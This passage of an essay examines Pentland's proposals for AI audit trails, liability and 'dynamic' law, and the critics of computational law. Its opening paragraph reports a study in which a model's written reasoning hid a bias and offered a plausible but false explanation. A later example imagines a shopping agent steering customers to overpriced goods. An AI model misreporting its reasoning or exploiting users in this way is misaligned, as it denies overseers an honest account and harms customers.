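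The agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such a log. In a 2023 study that Cheong and colleagues cite, Turpin and colleagues showed that the position of the correct option in the examples given to a model could bias its answer. This influence never appeared in the model's written reasoning, which contained a plausible explanation instead. The finding supports Pentland's advice to watch what a system does.

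### Privacy, small harms and large ones

A public log of loan decisions would expose every applicant's income and debts. In his interview, Pentland first says that the audit trails should be public, but later asks for an auditing regime "where the results are public", so it is somewhat unclear what he would publish. Publishing only the results is easier to defend. Under the Open Algorithms arrangement, an auditor could compute approval rates inside the bank and publish only the totals, while Ana alone saw her own file. The auditor would still need to know each applicant's ethnicity, which American rules generally bar lenders from asking about except on mortgage applications. South and colleagues acknowledge another risk for agents, which is that an identity provider that handles every login could follow a person's agents from one service to the next.

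Small harms spread over many people are hard to compensate. If a shopping agent steers a million customers to products that are overpriced by $5, they lose $5 million in total, but nobody will sue over $5. Someone with the right to search pooled logs could find the pattern, and a class action or a public regulator could then recover the money.

Very large harms are a harder problem for Pentland. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It has too little reason to be careful, and victims would recover only about 1% of their losses. Compulsory insurance might help, but for harms this large there is a better case for rules that apply before the product goes on sale.

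Even for ordinary harms, Pentland is more cautious in his co-authored work than in his interview. Cheong and colleagues argue that liability cannot deter the agent itself, which has no money or reputation to lose, and that it is hard to prove which of the companies behind it caused the harm. One firm may have trained the model, another hosted it and a third written its instructions. They suggest making companies strictly liable for defined kinds of harm, so that a company pays even if it was careful, and shifting the burden of proof to companies that hold the evidence. Without such changes, Ana might learn exactly what happened from a good audit trail and still not know whom to sue.

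### Audits that companies buy

An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak audit to look accountable. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied British and European laws on online platforms and warned that traditional auditing firms could dilute the ambitious methods researchers have developed.

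New York City has enforced a law of this kind, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers that rely on automated hiring tools must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The summary compares selection rates between groups, much as the auditor did at Ana's bank. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

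The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them.

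Pentland could fairly reply that New York required a summary, not an audit trail, so outsiders could not recalculate the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly addresses this. As Terzis and colleagues explain, vetted independent researchers can obtain data from the largest platforms through a regulator, so the platforms do not choose all of their examiners. But New York's experience suggests that a duty to publish achieves little unless officials look for companies that ignore it.

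### What the law requires so far

In the 2025 interview, Pentland called a new Californian law, evidently SB 53, only the "zeroeth step". The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties address the very large harms that liability handles badly, but they would not give Ana a record of her case.

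The EU's AI Act comes closer by requiring high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness, to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Authorities can demand the logs, but the Act does not make them public. Six months is short for someone who has to discover an error, find a lawyer and bring a claim. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

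Colorado has moved the other way. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one that Genasci Smith and colleagues describe as narrower.

### Liability and adjustable rules

Pentland's preference for liability is in tension with "Legal Dynamism", in which he and Mahari blamed punishment after the fact for banks' preoccupation with process. Liability for AI could have the same effect if courts asked whether the seller had been careful, because sellers would accumulate paperwork to show that they had. Strict liability would make that paperwork much less useful. Pentland doesn't use the term in the interview, but he says sellers should pay when their service causes harm, which suggests strict liability.

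The two plans could also work as stages. Pentland says that nobody has a coherent vision of how schools should use AI, so a legislature could hardly choose the goals, metrics and permitted range for a dynamic law on it today. It could start with logs and liability, learn which harms are common, and write the adjustable rules later. Pentland has not abandoned such rules. His closing keynote at FutureLaw in April 2026 was titled *Dynamic law for AI* (Pentland, 2026). Stanford's programme gives only the title, and *Stanford's FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (Stanford Law School, 2026) mentions the talk without describing its argument.

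In the first stage, companies would keep the best evidence against themselves, so many would prefer to record as little as possible. The legislature would therefore need to set at least one detailed rule from the start about what a company must log and how long it must keep the records.

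## Whether law can be written as code, and who would control it

When a law requires companies to log an AI system's decisions, someone still has to define what counts as a decision. If hiring software ranks 200 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten, the software could be said to have rejected 190 people or none. Lawyers would argue about this once a case arose, but the programmer who builds the log has to choose beforehand. Much of the criticism of computational law starts from this difference in timing. Most critics object to writing law as code or to replacing lawyers with software, and some of their objections do not apply to Pentland's proposals.

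### The case for keeping law in words

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels, makes the fullest case in *Code-Driven Law* (2020). She covers any legal rule or policy that a government, a legislature or a party to a contract has written in computer code. She cites Genesereth's work but not Pentland's.

To put a rule into code, a programmer has to break it into if-then steps and remove any ambiguity, which means choosing one interpretation before any case arises. With a written law, the parties can argue about its meaning once they know the facts, and an independent court has the last word. Hildebrandt writes that code-driven law folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke", so legislature, officials and courts no longer check one another.

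Suppose the law lets a benefits agency stop payments to anyone who unreasonably refuses a job. A claimant turns down night work because the last bus home leaves before the shift ends. A tribunal can accept that reason even if nobody had anticipated it. A program that accepts only illness and childcare as reasons will stop the payments. The programmer can add bus times to the list, but other claimants will have reasons that are not on it. Hildebrandt doubts that machine learning would solve this, because someone must still specify in advance how the system responds to what it learns, such as the risk score at which payments stop.

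This objection is strong against literal rules as code, though weaker against a dynamic law, which need not involve code and which officials can keep adjusting within a range. But a range only covers the kinds of change that the legislature foresaw. A road authority could raise the speed limit from 80 to 90, but a driver who did 120 to get a bleeding passenger to hospital would still need a court that could excuse her. Nothing in "Legal Dynamism" would remove that court, although a smart contract that enforced each new rule automatically might leave it little to do.

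Another of Hildebrandt's arguments applies to Pentland more directly. Following the German jurist Gustav Radbruch, she holds that law has three aims: certainty, justice and the achievement of policy goals. These often conflict, and she thinks a legal system goes wrong if one always overrides the others. A dynamic law is organised around policy goals. Pentland and Mahari would include fairness to groups among them, but a rule with good average results can still lead to an unjust decision in an individual case. Suppose a reporting rule leads banks to freeze the account of one innocent customer in 10,000, and every alternative has worse results overall. The regulator has good reason to keep the rule, but the customer still needs someone with the power to unfreeze the account.

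In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), Frank Pasquale argues that due process requires a responsible person to give reasons in ordinary language. He imagines a red-light camera that fines a motorist and takes the money from her bank account, with no appeal. No police officer's prejudice affects the fine, but the officer's responsibility has passed to the people who wrote the software, and the motorist cannot question them. Pasquale is writing about "legal futurists" who want to automate lawyers' work. He accepts a chatbot that issues fishing licences and favours software that helps lawyers over software that replaces them.

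Pasquale's argument is a serious problem for Pentland's input-output auditing, which does not require reasons for decisions. Ana learned from the log that she had scored 610 and needed 640 for her loan. Pasquale would also want someone at the bank to explain why the minimum is 640 and to answer for it. Hildebrandt similarly insists that explaining how software works does not legally justify its decision.

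Still, the reasons judges give can mislead. Pasquale himself cites a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost. The judges presumably did not mention football in their reasons, and the researchers found the effect by comparing sentences with outside events, much as Pentland would. The public therefore needs the records to discover such patterns, though a defendant still needs reasons to contest her own sentence.

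Devins, Felin and colleagues (2017), in *The Law and Big Data*, object to using law to optimise behaviour. They criticise "personalized law", in which software analyses past data and generates instructions for each person, but much of their criticism is also relevant to dynamic laws. They argue that people keep finding new uses for a rule, including loopholes, so any fixed set of variables goes out of date. Common law adapts because many judges respond to local conditions and gradually modify the rules. A central body that prescribes the best average behaviour would suppress that variety.

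Devins and colleagues overstate their case when they say that attempts to design legal institutions for preconceived objectives will inevitably fail, since regulators did eventually fix air bags and child-resistant packaging. The point about variety is better. Pentland and Mahari value the differences between American states as a natural experiment, but if a national regulator adopted the best-performing rule everywhere, it would have nothing left to compare the rule with. To keep learning, it would have to keep some places under a rule that seemed worse, and explain this to the people who lived there.

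The critics who name Pentland mostly address his social physics. P2P Foundation's *Alex Pentland on Datafying the Social for Frictionless Cybernetic Governance* applies to him the philosopher Dieter Mersch's criticism of cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. On this view, Pentland relies on people's participation but understands it too narrowly, because he focuses on technical coordination and measurement and neglects politics.

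Shoshana Zuboff has made the best-known version of the wider argument. In New Labor Forum, she describes companies' competition for surveillance revenue as a threat to "human autonomy and democratic sovereignty". She is criticising an economic system, which she distinguishes from the technology it uses. Risse's *On Surveillance Capitalism, Instrumentarian Power, and Social Physics* (2023) considers Pentland's ideas alongside her concept of instrumentarian power, the use of technology to learn enough about people to predict their behaviour and profit from it.

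The worry that computation will replace politics applies more to social physics than to "Legal Dynamism", which leaves the choice of goals to democratic debate. But it would also apply to a dynamic law if officials used data about what people do instead of asking them what they want. For example, drivers may speed on a road where most of them would vote for a lower limit.

### Coding a speed limit

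Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues had 52 programmers automate enforcement of a speed limit, and presented the experiment at a Stanford conference in April 2013, according to Robohub. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, and each programmer, working alone, wrote software to count the violations. Beyer reports in *Can We Harness AI?* (2023) that the limit was 55 miles per hour and that the driver rarely exceeded it, never by more than 10.

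The researchers gave groups of programmers different instructions. A group told to enforce the letter of the law issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive, while a group told to enforce its intent issued one.

Much of the difference came from what counted as a single offence. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that the sensor took readings continuously, so a programmer could treat every reading above 55 mph as an offence or treat a whole run of them as one. Suppose a car does 57 for 30 seconds on a downhill stretch and the sensor takes a reading every second. The driver could get 30 tickets, one ticket, or none if the programmer allows a margin of a few mph. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set to 55.

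The gap between 498 tickets and one partly reflects the instructions, so competent programmers given the same brief might not differ as much. A legislature could also remove most of the uncertainty by defining an offence and a margin. But the experiment shows how heavily a plain numerical limit relies on police officers to ignore most violations. A government that hands enforcement to software can make the law far stricter without changing its text. The students overwhelmingly said no when the researchers asked whether they would want such systems to monitor their own driving.

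A dynamic speed limit would have the same problem, since changing the limit does not settle how to count offences. Its metrics also need interpretation. If police start recording scraped bumpers as accidents, the daily count will rise even though the road is no more dangerous, and the authority may lower the limit unnecessarily.

EU law limits lorry drivers to nine hours of driving a day, or ten hours on no more than two days a week, and a digital tachograph in the cab already applies this rule by counting the hours. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, found difficulties even in terms the regulation defines, such as driving time. Disputes over these calculations have reached courts in Spain, France and Germany. For example, if a driver sets out on Sunday evening and completes ten hours on Monday morning,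 that long day falls in two weeks, and the software has to assign it to one of them.

Guintchev and colleagues compare ordinary and formal language as ways of writing such a rule, without recommending one over the other. If the rule is in ordinary language, programmers must choose between interpretations, so different programs may treat the same driver differently. A formal language removes that choice, but most drivers could not read it, and they may get a decision without the reasons they would need to contest it.

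Software can misapply a law even when the law is clear enough. In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used software to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the software spread annual income evenly over the year. A person who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had rightly claimed benefits. The scheme led to litigation and a Royal Commission, which Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, counts among the official responses to automated government.

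Language models could make coding a law much cheaper. Wiles asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four English rules into a formal logic that a computer can run. Three of the translations looked right but encoded the wrong rule. One of the rules required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The model's code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have counted as zero kilometres away. Another rule required a manager's secretary to write down the manager's duties. The code also applied this requirement to the secretary of a man who was not a manager, contrary to the model's own note on that test.

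Wiles noticed all three errors only while preparing the paper. The test used four rules, one session and a model that is now almost three years old, so it shows little about what current models can do. Wiles expects newer models to translate better, and a few well-chosen test cases would have exposed these mistakes. Even a better model could not determine whether the legislature wanted 498 tickets or one, because both groups of students had done what the researchers asked.

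### Code alongside text

A government can publish code while keeping the written law as the only authority. Hildebrandt's conference paper *Introductory Address* (2023) distinguishes this use of code from computational law proper, where a program's output itself has legal force. She thinks computational law proper has no future in constitutional democracies. She considers the gap between a rule and its execution, which enthusiasts often want to close, a protection because it lets an independent court stop the government from judging its own case.

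She is also wary of the milder version, because legislators who draft with software may start to write only rules that software can handle. *Research Study on Computational Law* (McBride and Diver, 2024), part of a project that Hildebrandt led, orders the techniques by their likely impact: machine-readable labels on legal documents, then drafting text and code in parallel, then laws that are digital from the start.

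Even when the legal text has authority over the code, the code's decision may be the only one most people get. If an agency's software decides 100,000 claims a year and 500 people appeal, the programmer's interpretation of the law decides the other 99,500 claims. Whether this matters depends on how often the software is wrong, which no one can tell from the appeals alone.

Giovanni Sileno's *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) is a reply to Hildebrandt. Sileno, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, accepts many of her criticisms of existing systems but sees the problems as gaps in the technology. He argues that designers should assume any automated decision may be wrong, and should build in ways for people to appeal and for courts to overrule the system. In the benefits example, a tribunal that accepted the claimant's reason would send its ruling back to the agency, which would change the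 program and reopen similar cases.

Sileno's proposal is conceptual but a good answer to the objection that code is necessarily fixed. It is fairly close to Hildebrandt's own "legal protection by design", under which engineers and lawyers would build rights such as appeal into automated systems. Sileno and Hildebrandt differ mainly over how much of this a computer can handle.

Pentland's audit trails would help, because an agency can reopen similar cases only if it has recorded why it refused each claim. A dynamic law would also need a record of its versions, because a driver accused of doing 95 at ten past two should be able to prove that the limit was 100 then.

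### Who sets the goals and changes the rules

Sileno also points out that legislators sometimes leave a law vague on purpose, because stating exactly what they want would commit them on issues where their supporters disagree. This is awkward for Pentland, because a dynamic law requires legislators to state exactly what they want. A majority might agree that banks should report "reasonable" suspicions but disagree over whether finding one crime justifies 50 needless reports.

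Defenders could reply that if the legislature does not make this trade-off, bank employees and regulators will, and voters will not hear about it. That is a good argument for stating goals openly, but it also suggests that legislatures will seldom pass dynamic laws on the subjects that divide them most.

Once the goals and a range are set, somebody has to choose within that range. For the reporting scheme, Pentland and Mahari would accept a consortium of financial institutions making that choice. This fits their call for democratic goals and agreed limits only if the range leaves the consortium nothing important to decide.

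Even within limits set by a legislature, a consortium could probably still adjust a rule to favor its own members. For example, a legislature might let the consortium require reports on suspicious transactions above a threshold it chooses between $3,000 and $10,000. If raising the threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 means 60,000 fewer reports a year, and each report costs a member bank $50, the members save $3 million a year. Most victims of any crimes missed as a result would not be members. The consortium therefore has a reason to choose $10,000 whatever the data show, and doing so would be legal. A narrower range would limit the damage, but it would also limit what anyone could learn from adjusting the rule.

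Banks know more than a regulator about how money moves and what checks cost, so it makes sense to involve them. The consortium could propose each revision and publish its data, while a public regulator would make the decision and give reasons that customers could challenge in court. Pentland and Mahari end their article by listing the safeguards for fair rulemaking among the open questions.

In another article in the same series, *Justice in a Vacuum?* (2023), Pentland, Mahari and South were much more alert to private power. They imagined private tribunals for cryptocurrency disputes. If the loser refused to pay, other members would charge her a penalty on future deals until she paid. They warned that a large tribunal would attract members because it could enforce its judgments better. Members would then find it hard to leave, and the tribunal could start to issue self-serving judgments.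 A very rich member might become "too big for justice" by threatening anyone who tried to impose a penalty. They concluded that a fully decentralised system did not currently seem feasible. A bank consortium would face similar dangers, since a small bank would find it hard to stay outside it or defy its largest member.

### The legal singularity

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie make the most ambitious case for computable law in their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). According to Markou, they expect that computers will eventually give an immediate and just answer to practically any legal question. They regard legal uncertainty as a main source of injustice, because rich people can exploit it and poor people cannot afford advice. They report that their models predict the outcome of cases under one doctrine of American tax law with over 90% accuracy.

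They also answer critics by arguing that computable law uses the same materials as ordinary legal reasoning, established rules and established facts. They accuse Pasquale and others of defending complexity that benefits lawyers, and cite research on misclassification in American federal courts, which they say particularly harms women and people of colour. They argue that most citizens already cannot find out what the law requires of them, so computers would not take away a certainty that people now have.

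The last point applies far beyond America. A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot get before a court. Byrom, in a position paper on computation and access to justice, cites an estimate that 5.1 billion people, about two-thirds of the world's population, lack meaningful access to justice.

Markou agrees that law is slow, expensive and unequal, but thinks computational law would make these problems worse. Ordinary people have even less access to the contracts and technical committees that shape government software than they have to courts. He also doubts that accurate prediction amounts to legal reasoning. A supreme court can overturn a hundred earlier decisions with one judgment, but a model trained on all 101 cases would treat the new judgment as just one more example. A designer could program the model to give that judgment priority, but someone would first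 have to answer the legal question of which old cases it overruled.

Markou mainly argues that courts need time to hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals, and that this "structured friction" lets law keep its rules while remaining open to changing them. LPE Project's *Critiquing Legal Futurism and Imagining a Radical Emancipatory Legal Liberalism* similarly complains that futurists treat the legal system as a data set and ignore how far its legitimacy depends on review and contestation. Both are right that delay can protect people's chance to contest decisions and have them reviewed, but some delay protects nobody. For example, a claimant may lose her home while waiting a year for a benefits appeal.

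Most of this debate does not apply to Pentland's proposals. He does not promise to abolish legal uncertainty, and a dynamic law presupposes that its drafters will make mistakes. But one of Markou's criticisms does apply. Markou argues that automation moves discretion out of the courtroom and into decisions about what to measure and where to set the thresholds, which people affected by a rule can seldom challenge. The official who decides whether a scraped bumper counts as an accident may have more influence over a dynamic speed limit than any judge. Public agreement on the measures is unlikely to help, since few voters will follow a debate about what counts as an accident. A driver who gets a ticket would therefore need the right to dispute the accident figures behind the limit, as well as the speed camera's reading.
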